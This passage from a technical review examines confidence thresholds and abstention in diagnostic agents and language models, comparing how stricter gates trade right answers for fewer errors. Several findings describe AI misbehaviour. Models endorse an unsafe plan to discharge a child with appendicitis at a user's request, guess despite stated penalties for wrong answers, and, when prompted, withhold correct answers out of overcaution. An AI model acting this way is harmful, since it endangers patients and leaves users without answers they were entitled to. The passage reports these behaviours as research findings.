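Confidence fell in both tests. Without the history, the agent made about three times as many errors, but it handed over so many more cases that the answers it kept were almost as accurate as before. With the altered results, it kept only 20 to 25 cases per run. That prevented most of the harm, since only about four wrong diagnoses passed per run, as in the original run, but errors rose from 1.5% to 15.7% of the answers that passed. An operator relying on the error rate measured on complete records would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of ten.

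These tests removed support for the right diagnosis. Evidence that supports a wrong one may be harder to guard against. In each of the four errors that passed the threshold in the original run, a single imaging report had raised the agent's confidence from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that as its diagnosis. It had never ordered the pancreatic enzymes. When the researchers added an enzyme result from the record, the diagnosis didn't change, but confidence dropped to 0.62 and the gate would have blocked it. (Another of the four is debatable. The agent reported bleeding after a gallbladder operation, while the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.)

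The agent can also assign a disease a high probability before doing any tests. The researchers separately tracked how likely the agent considered each disease after every step. One patient's history mentioned cholecystitis as the reason for a recent operation, and the agent initially gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89, although surgeons had already removed the gallbladder. It gave the true cause, a blood clot in the lung, 0.05 and raised this to 0.96 only after a chest scan. A gate that required 0.80 on these early probabilities would have let the agent commit to cholecystitis before any tests.

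### Two thresholds for reading a medical image

EVADE, the system Raiaan and Fahad built, uses confidence both to decide whether to look again and to decide whether to answer. Its score is a weighted average of the number the model states and the geometric mean of its answer-token probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question about the whole image. If the score reaches the first threshold, EVADE gives that answer.
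2. Otherwise the model picks the region most relevant to the question, and EVADE enlarges it. The model answers again from the enlarged view.
3. If the two answers agree, EVADE compares the higher of their two scores with the second threshold. It answers if the score is high enough and abstains if not.
4. If they disagree, the model sees both views together and answers a third time. EVADE gives this answer if its score reaches the second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

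Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.70. A first answer at 0.60 triggers a second look. If the enlarged view gives the same answer at 0.75, EVADE commits to it. If the second score is only 0.65, it abstains even though the answers agree.

The table compares EVADE with answering every question and with a plain threshold on the model's confidence. Coverage is in brackets.

| Questions | Answer everything | Plain threshold | EVADE |
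|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 74.1% right | 71.6% (78.5%) | 72.0% (96.8%) |
| SLAKE | 70.7% right | 59.6% (46.4%) | 66.9% (84.9%) |
| PathVQA | 63.9% right | 68.0% (55.7%) | 68.9% (70.5%) |

On SLAKE, the plain threshold let through answers that were right 60% of the time and withheld answers that, by subtraction, were right about 80% of the time. This happened because the model was more confident when it was wrong. The same rule improved accuracy on PathVQA, so an operator who had tested it only there would not have seen this problem.

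EVADE reduced the expected calibration error on all three sets, by 23% to 45%. But on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the answers it gave were slightly less accurate than if it had answered every question. Raiaan and Fahad found no significant change in accuracy and describe it as preserved. Still, an operator using these settings on SLAKE would have left 15% of the questions unanswered without gaining accuracy. EVADE ranked the SLAKE answers much better than the model's raw confidence did, so a stricter second threshold might have improved accuracy.

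The enlarged view itself contributed little. Replacing the chosen region with a random one, or showing the model the whole image a second time, made little difference to calibration or ranking. Removing the check for agreement worsened calibration on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, so the benefit on those datasets seems to come from comparing two answers, whatever the second view shows. A model better at interpreting detail than this 7-billion-parameter one might gain more from the zoom.

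### Stopping a reasoning model when it seems confident

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and much of it can be unnecessary. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five such models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching the answer they would eventually give. A confidence threshold could in principle stop the reasoning earlier. Deciding when to stop resembles a diagnostic agent's choice between committing to a plausible hypothesis and continuing to investigate.

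The researchers took complete chains of reasoning on five sets of mathematics and science problems and had the model give a trial answer after each step. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. When the score first passed 0.95, the trial answer was wrong 44% of the time on average. Stopping after three identical trial answers in a row did worse, with 64% wrong. Those three answers came from successive points in one chain of reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate runs.

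Some of these problems were too hard for the models even without an early stop. But when allowed to continue, the models reached the right answer after 42% of the wrong stops triggered by confidence and 55% of those triggered by repeated answers, so a high score often appeared while the model was still correcting its answer.

Min and colleagues then tested whether a better threshold would solve the problem, varying it from 0.93 to 0.97 for one model on two sets of problems. They found no clear setting that was both safe and efficient. On OlympiadBench, which has competition problems, the model often stopped at a wrong answer even with the stricter thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the error rate fell only at settings that saved little reasoning. They tested a narrow range on a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't rule out a workable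 threshold for other models.

The paper's own system, PUMA, still uses confidence, but only after a small separate model detects that a new reasoning step mostly repeats the previous one. PUMA then requests a trial answer. To stop, it normally needs a confidence score above 0.98, the same answer at the next repetitive step, and no large drop in confidence between the two. A fallback rule with a lower threshold ends long stretches of repetition. Across the five models, PUMA cut generated text by 26% on average without reducing accuracy.

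In tests on one model, removing the confidence requirement lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 53.7%, and removing the repetition detector instead lowered it to 56.1%. A diagnostic agent could similarly trust a high confidence score only once new results have stopped changing its list of hypotheses.

### Scores with only a few values

A threshold gives an operator fine control only if the scores are spread out. With Score B in the ten invented cases, every threshold from 0.41 to 0.80 passes the same five diagnoses. Lowering the threshold from 0.41 to 0.40 passes all ten.

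Several of the methods produce only a few distinct scores. The models that Goel and colleagues tested produced only two extreme values. If an agent's score is the share of five runs that agree with its answer, any threshold above 0.80 requires all five to agree, so thresholds of 0.85 and 0.99 are equivalent. The equal weights in Abbasian and colleagues' symptom-checking agent also make different thresholds equivalent. Telling a model to report more decimal places may spread the scores out, but the extra digits help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones.

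Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give an unusually clear example from outside diagnosis. POLAR checks the actions of AI agents that handle tasks such as changing flight bookings, and blocks those that would be too hard to undo. Its score measures how reversible a plan is, not how likely it is to be right. People set the values for each type of action by hand, and a plan gets the score of its least reversible step. As a result, 979 plans that had passed the standard threshold of 0.80 had only four different scores: 372 had 1.00, 291 had 0.99, 211 had 0.855 and 105 had 0.81. The effect of raising the threshold follows directly:

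| Threshold | Plans that still pass |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.81 | 979 (100%) |
| 0.82 to 0.85 | 874 (89%) |
| 0.86 to 0.99 | 663 (68%) |
| 1.00 | 372 (38%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.86 would block 211 plans, raising it from 0.86 to 0.99 would block no more, and raising it from 0.99 to 1.00 would block another 291.

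## What happens when the threshold is raised: measured results

Researchers test the effect of a stricter threshold with a sweep, in which they run an agent on cases with known answers and score it at a range of settings. The Graph of States sweep could only show answers becoming more or less exact, because that agent can't abstain. Three other systems can abstain, and their results show how many right answers an operator gives up for each error avoided. Only MoBayes, of these three, makes diagnoses. TrustEHRAgent answers questions about hospital records and Chain-of-Self-Questioning answers general-knowledge questions, but both use the same kind of gate.

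### How MoBayes calculates its confidence

*MoBayes* describes an agent that questions patients, using a language model only to turn each reply into a structured entry and to word the next question. A separate program updates the probability of each disease, chooses the questions and decides when to stop. It uses a table that gives the probability of each answer for each disease. For the main test, the researchers built this table from about a million synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases and 314 features, such as symptoms, habits and past illnesses.

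After each reply, the program multiplies the current probability of every disease by

c × P(answer | disease) + (1 − c)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(answer | disease) comes from the table, and c reflects how clear the reply was. A plain "yes" has a c of 1, which gives the ordinary Bayesian update, and "I think so" has a c of 0.5, which weakens it.

Suppose the agent is considering three diseases and asks about fever. The numbers are invented.

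| | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the question | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance of fever with this disease | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability after a clear "yes" | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probability after "I think so" | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

With a threshold τ (tau) of 0.70, the agent could commit to flu after the clear reply but not after the hesitant one.

The program picks the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the example, entropy starts at 1.36 bits. A clear "yes" would lower it to 1.09 and a clear "no" to 0.83. The program calculates a 61% chance of a "yes", so the question should lower entropy to 0.99 bits on average, a reduction of 0.37.

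The agent asks at least 12 questions, then commits to a disease as soon as its confidence in that disease reaches the threshold τ. If it reaches its question limit before that happens, it abstains.

The program calculates its probabilities exactly, but they can still be wrong because it treats a patient's answers as independent once the disease is known. If two questions cover much the same pain, it counts the evidence twice, as the agent that reread one disk log did.

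### Fifty simulated patients

The researchers tested MoBayes with six language models on 50 simulated patients. GPT-5.4-nano played all the patients and was also one of the six models tested. The table shows results for two of the six, with the published percentages converted into numbers of patients. "Acc." is selective accuracy.

| τ | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: right / wrong / withheld | Acc. | GPT-5.4-nano: right / wrong / withheld | Acc. |
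|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 / 13 / 0 | 74% | 39 / 11 / 0 | 78% |
| 0.20 | 37 / 11 / 2 | 77% | 39 / 9 / 2 | 81% |
| 0.40 | 36 / 10 / 4 | 78% | 38 / 8 / 4 | 83% |
| 0.60 | 30 / 7 / 13 | 81% | 35 / 8 / 7 | 81% |
| 0.70 | 29 / 4 / 17 | 88% | 32 / 8 / 10 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 28 / 4 / 18 | 88% | 31 / 5 / 14 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 28 / 1 / 21 | 97% | 28 / 4 / 18 | 88% |

With Gemini, raising τ from 0 to 0.95 increases selective accuracy from 74% to 97% and reduces coverage from 100% to 58%. Per 100 patients, that means 24 fewer wrong diagnoses and 18 fewer right ones. In Chow's terms, the change is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis does at least three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good. With GPT-5.4-nano, the same change results in only 14 fewer wrong diagnoses per 100 patients and 22 fewer right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does at least about 1.6 times as much harm as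 a right one does good.

Raising the threshold does not always make the agent safer. When τ rises from 0.40 to 0.70 with GPT-5.4-nano, the gate withholds six more diagnoses, all of them correct, so selective accuracy falls from 83% to 80%. An operator who made this change would have sent six more patients to a doctor without preventing any errors.

Incorrect input may explain why some errors persist at a higher threshold. The researchers examined GPT-5.4-nano's nine wrong diagnoses at the setting they chose for it. In six, the agent had recorded "yes" for more than two features absent from the patient's profile. The program counts these false replies as evidence, so it can assign a high probability to the wrong disease.

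The 97% for Gemini is also uncertain, because it represents 28 right answers out of 29, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to almost 100%. For the other five models, selective accuracy at τ = 0.95 was between 83% and 90%, whereas calibrated scores would give at least 95% on average. The groups are small and the models saw the same patients, but the results suggest that MoBayes is overconfident at the top of its range. The results for Gemma 4 31B cover even fewer patients than the others, since the percentages fit a total of 28, not 50.

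The sweep also doesn't measure what happens when a lower threshold ends the questioning earlier. The researchers let every session run to completion and then applied each value of τ to the final probabilities. A live agent stops the first time a disease reaches τ. At 0.95, it would diagnose every patient counted as answered in the sweep, though perhaps differently, as well as patients whose leading disease reached 0.95 and later fell below it. Its coverage would be at least as high as in the table, and its selective accuracy could well be lower. These differences could be larger at τ = 0.20, where a live agent might often stop soon after the twelfth question.

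### The harmonic score of accuracy and coverage

To choose one setting for each model, the researchers used the harmonic mean of selective accuracy and coverage:

2 × selective accuracy × coverage / (selective accuracy + coverage)

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so an agent can't score well by answering only a few easy cases. Gemini's score peaks at 86% when τ is 0.20 and drops to 73% when τ is 0.95. The researchers chose each model's τ using the same 50 patients they reported results on, so the reported scores are probably slightly too high.

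A more serious problem is that the formula ignores how much harm an error does. Suppose a right diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. Gemini then totals 37 − 44 = −7 points at τ = 0.20 and 28 − 4 = 24 points at τ = 0.95. The harmonic score favours τ = 0.20, which under this scoring is worse than having no agent.

The score's bias toward coverage also affects comparisons between systems. In another test with 100 simulated patients, one rival agent diagnosed all of them, was right 56 times and scored 72%. Another diagnosed nine, was right about seven times and scored 16%. The first agent made about 49 more right diagnoses and 42 more wrong ones, and whether that is better depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

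The full formula has a weight, α, that an operator can raise to emphasise accuracy. The researchers kept it at 0.5, which treats the two measures equally. For Gemini, α would have to exceed about 0.72 for τ = 0.95 to score higher than τ = 0.20. But α isn't the penalty for an error, and an operator who knows that penalty can compare total points directly.

### The same threshold on different patients

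The researchers also tested whether a threshold keeps its effect when the patients change. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each to write a probability table for the same 18 diseases. Each model also supplied the probabilities for generating a set of test patients. The researchers then ran MoBayes with each probability table on both sets of patients. The results table gives selective accuracy, with coverage in brackets.

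| τ | GPT-5.4's table, its own patients | GPT-5.4's table, Gemini's patients | Gemini's table, its own patients | Gemini's table, GPT-5.4's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% (100%) | 52% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 42% (100%) |
| 0.40 | 83% (72%) | 70% (60%) | 79% (76%) | 57% (56%) |
| 0.70 | 100% (40%) | 68% (44%) | 90% (40%) | 75% (24%) |
| 0.90 | 100% (32%) | 80% (30%) | 100% (16%) | 78% (18%) |

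At τ = 0.70, MoBayes with GPT-5.4's table answered 20 patients (40%) from GPT-5.4's own set and got them all right. On Gemini's patients, it answered 22 (44%) and got seven wrong, an error rate of 32%. An operator watching only coverage would have seen it rise slightly and missed the increase in errors.

The first set of patients is close to an ideal case and matches the table better than real patients will. The researchers drew each symptom independently, as the program assumes, and the probabilities came from the same model that generated the table.

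The same setting carries a different risk because τ applies to a calculated probability, which is accurate only if the table is. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and the table lists a symptom as occurring in 90% of patients with the first and 10% of patients with the second. For a patient who reports the symptom, the calculated probability of the first disease is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If 60% of local patients with the second disease also have the symptom, the true probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. The agent passes a threshold of 0.80 in both places, but its diagnosis is wrong for 10% of these patients where the table is accurate and 40% of them at the local site.

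In the experiment, the two models gave similar probabilities for the features they shared, with a correlation of 0.93. But GPT-5.4 listed 160 features and Gemini 89, and only 45 had the same name. MoBayes could use 43% or 59% of a patient's features, depending on the direction of the test. Missing evidence alone should make an agent less sure, so something else must have raised the scores of wrong diagnoses. One possibility is that simulated patients answered "no" about symptoms their profiles didn't cover.

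A higher threshold can restore some of the accuracy, but it reduces coverage. With GPT-5.4's table, an operator who wants at least 80% selective accuracy can use τ = 0.40 on GPT-5.4's patients and answer 72% of them. On Gemini's patients, the same target requires τ = 0.90, and coverage drops to 30%.

Accuracy also depends on how patients talk. In a test with GPT-5.4-nano and the original 49 diseases, MoBayes gave a diagnosis to 96% of distrustful patients, who replied tersely, and 96% of confused patients. Of its diagnoses, 88% were correct for the distrustful patients and 71% for the confused ones.

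### TrustEHRAgent: how many right answers survive an error limit

Some operators may prefer to start by setting an acceptable error rate. In *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, Song, Jeong and Sung (2025) measured how many correct answers an agent can still give under such a limit. Their system, TrustEHRAgent, searches hospital databases to answer questions such as which drugs doctors most often prescribed after a heart complication.

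The agent writes code for each search and rates its confidence in each step from 0 to 10. The same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then reviews the question, the steps and the answer, and rates the answer from 0 to 4. The confidence score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, divided by 4. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4, 0.3 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 2, the average is 3.5 and the score is 0.875. Averaging gives finer scores than the five ratings alone.

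The tests used two databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, with 580 questions each. For each error limit, Song and colleagues found the threshold that kept the most correct answers while staying within the limit. The table shows correct answers as a share of all questions.

| Wrong answers allowed among those given | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| At most 50% | 62.1% | 59.8% |
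| At most 30% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| At most 10% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The 50% limit changes nothing because the agent already meets it. Under the 30% limit, which is still lax for a hospital, the agent loses 29% of its right answers on MIMIC-III and 58% on eICU. Under the 10% limit, it hardly ever answers, giving about 19 right answers on MIMIC-III and 13 on eICU.

These are best-case figures, since Song and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. An operator has to set the threshold first, and the same value could exceed the limit on new questions. (Statistical methods can certify a limit in advance, but this measure doesn't.)

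Some agents can't meet a limit at any threshold. Song and colleagues added the same confidence method to two simpler agents, each of which answered 40.5% of the eICU questions correctly. No threshold raised either agent's selective accuracy to 50%. Their confidence scores evidently didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for a threshold to help.

### Chain-of-Self-Questioning: little change, then a sudden drop

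The broadest of these sweeps covers 11 language models. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested them on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. In the main version of the method, called Chain-of-Self-Questioning, a model works through three steps:

1. It lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. For each piece, it states the fact it would rely on and its confidence in that fact, from 0 to 100.
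3. If the average confidence reaches τ, the model answers using the facts that passed. Otherwise it abstains.

The table gives averages per 100 questions. In the first row, the models had to reason silently and then choose an option, with no chance to abstain.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 86.9 | 13.1 | 0 | 86.9% |
| τ = 0.50 | 83.6 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 88.5% |
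| τ = 0.70 | 83.5 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 88.6% |
| τ = 0.80 | 83.2 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 88.8% |
| τ = 0.90 | 78.7 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 89.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 makes almost no difference, because the models' confidence scores cluster together. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 nearly doubles the number of unanswered questions, removing 1.6 wrong answers and 4.5 right ones per 100 questions.

The difference between the first two rows isn't due to the threshold alone. Chain-of-Self-Questioning also changes the prompts, and the final prompt lets the model abstain even after it passes the gate.

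When required to answer every question, the same model correctly answered about 69% of those withheld at τ = 0.90. It got the other 31% wrong, compared with an expected 13% if questions were withheld at random, so the confidence scores carry some information about which answers are wrong.

The same τ also had different effects on different models. At 0.90, DeepSeek Flash left 24% of questions unanswered and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

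Changing the questions had an even larger effect. Şenol also gave five of the models 300 ordinary factual questions that required a short written answer. At τ = 0.90, selective accuracy was 67%, so a third of the answers were wrong, compared with a tenth on the multiple-choice questions. The two tests score answers differently, which may explain part of the gap. Şenol doesn't treat τ as a probability and leaves open whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions will suit another.

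### The price of avoiding an error

The table gives all three systems' results per 100 cases so that they are comparable. Each row compares a system's results when it answers every case with its results at a strict setting. The last column gives the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided.

| System and test | Strict setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right lost per error avoided |
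|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | τ = 0.95 | 74 → 56 | 26 → 2 | 0.75 |
| MoBayes, GPT-5.4-nano | τ = 0.95 | 78 → 56 | 22 → 8 | 1.6 |
| TrustEHRAgent, MIMIC-III | At most 30% wrong | 62 → 44 | 38 → 19 or fewer | 0.95 or less |
| TrustEHRAgent, eICU | At most 30% wrong | 60 → 25 | 40 → 11 or fewer | 1.2 or less |
| Chain-of-Self-Questioning, multiple choice | τ = 0.90 | 87 → 79 | 13 → 9 | 2.0 |
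| Chain-of-Self-Questioning, short answers | τ = 0.90 | 59 → 56 | 41 → 27 | 0.2 |

By Chow's rule, the strict setting is better than answering everything if one error outweighs more right answers than the number in the last column. A hospital where one wrong diagnosis outweighs five right ones would choose the strict setting in every row. A service where a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good would choose it only in the last row.

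The number of right answers withheld for each error avoided depends partly on how often the model is wrong. On the short-answer questions, the models were wrong 41% of the time, so a withheld answer was quite likely to be an error. On the multiple-choice questions, they were wrong only 13% of the time, and the threshold mostly withheld right answers. As an agent improves, its threshold may therefore withhold more right answers for each error avoided, unless its confidence scores get better at identifying the remaining errors.

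In all three systems, a strict setting reduced the number of wrong answers but also eliminated some right ones. The effect is uneven, so an operator can't estimate the results of an untested setting by interpolating linearly between two tested ones.

Selective accuracy usually rises, but it can fall, as it did with GPT-5.4-nano. It also fell on one of the medical image sets Raiaan and Fahad used, even though they had tuned their thresholds on separate development images.

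### Measures that hide lost answers

A single score can make a strict threshold look much better or much worse than it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that any single score over all cases has to assign some value to an abstention. Common scores assign very different values. The table applies these scores to MoBayes with Gemini.

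| Measure | τ = 0 | τ = 0.95 | Value of a withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all cases | 74% | 56% | Same as a wrong answer |
| Wrong answers, share of all cases | 26% | 2% | Same as a right answer |
| Right minus wrong, share of all cases | 48% | 54% | Halfway between the two |
| Selective accuracy | 74% | 97% | Left out of the calculation |

Reporting only the second or fourth row hides the nine right diagnoses that the gate withheld. The share of wrong answers is especially easy to improve, since withholding half of the diagnoses at random would cut it from 26% to about 13%. Random withholding wouldn't improve selective accuracy, but that measure can make an agent that rarely answers look excellent. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has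 the higher selective accuracy but gives a right answer to fewer than 5% of all questions, compared with 72% for the second.

Zhang and colleagues also measure the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. For Gemini at τ = 0.95, it is 12 of 21 (57%), and for GPT-5.4-nano, it is 7 of 18 (39%). A share below half means the gate withholds more correct answers than wrong ones, though the share also depends on how many errors the agent makes.

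To compare two systems fairly, Zhang and colleagues adjust the threshold until both answer the same share of cases. With MoBayes, this removes much of the apparent difference between the two language models. Gemini at τ = 0.80 and GPT-5.4-nano at τ = 0.95 each diagnosed 32 of the 50 patients, 28 of them correctly. An operator who replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4-nano would have to raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 to keep the same coverage and number of errors.

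## Asking or training a model to be more cautious

The gates described so far operate outside the language model, comparing a score or a count of evidence with a threshold. An operator could instead write the desired caution into the prompt, for example "give a diagnosis only if you are at least 90% sure", and let the model decide. This needs no extra software and can be used with any model, but it gives the operator control over risk only if changing the number changes the model's behaviour.

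### What models do by default

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the right option from half of 500 MedQA medical exam questions. They told five models to pick the best answer, or to abstain if no option fitted, so any choice on an altered question was a mistake. The models still picked an option on 55% to 81% of the altered questions.

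The researchers then added a safety prompt that encouraged the models to abstain when uncertain. They also tested the models with and without this prompt on 861 open-ended health questions and on 191 adversarial requests that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, with and without the prompt.

| Model | Exam questions, right option removed | Open-ended health questions | Adversarial requests |
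|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The prompt helped every model on every test, but it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered exam questions. For four of the five models, the drop was only about 1 percentage point. Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions, lost more. Even with the prompt, the models picked a wrong option on nearly half of the altered questions on average.

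On the open-ended questions, the models' caution depended heavily on how alarming the case sounded. When important details were missing, they answered prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases that mentioned no danger signs, but in only 5% to 36% of urgent cases. An agent with this habit could be careful with chest pain but still answer too early on a vague complaint that turns out to be serious.

A user's explicit request can also override the model's assessment. In one adversarial case, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan both with and without the safety prompt, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

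Newer models still differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measures this with a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines or answers only in part. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the autumn 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4% each on certain effort settings.

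Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of answers right, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it couldn't answer on which it guessed anyway, would then be about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, so a low rate is little evidence of how much a model knows.

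The default can also change from one release to the next. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. An operator who had tuned a prompt for the older model would have had to retest the prompt on the new one.

### Stating a confidence target

Models may guess partly because the usual tests reward it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

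They propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses

t / (1 − t)

This is Chow's rule in reverse, starting from the threshold and working out the cost of an error. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 0.60 chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, and one with a 0.90 chance earns 0.6. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would make answering worthwhile from 0.67.)

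Stating the target matters because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model scores higher than a cautious one when the penalty is small, and lower when it is large. If the instructions give the target, one model can adapt and do well at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check for it by asking the same questions at several targets, without the model having to report a probability. The model should answer fewer questions as the target rises, and at a target of 0.75 at least 75% of the answers it gives should be right.

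An operator could put the same instruction in a diagnostic agent's prompt. But Kalai and colleagues present it as a way to improve tests, and leave open whether existing models would follow it.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.91, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is above 0.99. The models' stated confidence and willingness to answer hardly changed as the penalty rose. They answered almost every question even when the penalty made frequent abstention the best policy.

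The researchers also replaced the models' decisions with an external rule that compared each stated confidence with the threshold for the announced penalty. The table gives results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled for penalty size, and always abstaining would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score, model decides | Score, external rule decides |
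|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

GPT-5-nano reported confidence of about 50% on average, far too low to justify answering when a wrong answer carried a penalty of 10, yet it usually answered. When the researchers explicitly told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, almost nothing changed.

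The external rule improved the score of all ten models, but every score stayed below zero, so withholding every answer would have been slightly better. The rule applied the right threshold, but the models' confidence was far too high, and no threshold derived from the penalty alone can correct for that.

These models may still abstain more often when they are less confident. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model first answered and gave its confidence, then decided separately whether to commit to the answer. Its confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Both findings can hold if a model withholds the answers it is least sure of but keeps roughly the same cutoff whatever the penalty.

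#### Paying a model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to make prompts work better by also offering points for "I don't know". Their prompt asks for a confidence score, announces the points for each outcome and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses c and abstaining earns g, answering is the better choice when the probability of being right is above

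(c + g) / (R + c)

The researchers tested some extreme values on GPT-5 mini with PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. The coverage figures below follow from the other published rates and correspond to a version of the prompt without the five principles.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Best threshold | Coverage | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
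| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had no visible effect. When the reward for abstaining was raised, the model answered fewer questions, but it still answered 43% of them when even an answer certain to be correct would have scored 39 points less than abstaining. The reward therefore makes the model more cautious without setting a particular threshold.

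The wording of the rest of the prompt mattered more than the size of the penalty. With the first row's points and the five principles, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It answered 76% when the researchers removed the announced points, and 25% when they instead removed the request for a confidence score. An operator who edits such a prompt could unintentionally change how much risk the agent takes.

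The prompt was fairly good at choosing which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues compared the full version of the prompt with an external threshold on stated confidence, set so that both answered the same number of questions. The error rate with the prompt was 3 points higher for GPT-5 mini, 1 point lower for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6 points lower for Llama 3 8B, an older small model. So a prompt can choose which answers to withhold about as well as a simple threshold, but the operator has to find out by trial how many it will withhold.

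### When permission to abstain goes too far

A prompt can also make a model withhold answers it would have got right. Zong and colleagues told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. Without that instruction, each model had answered at least 96% of the questions. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered 70%, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini for its best guess afterwards and found that it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

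Even offering the option can have this effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 62% to 23%.

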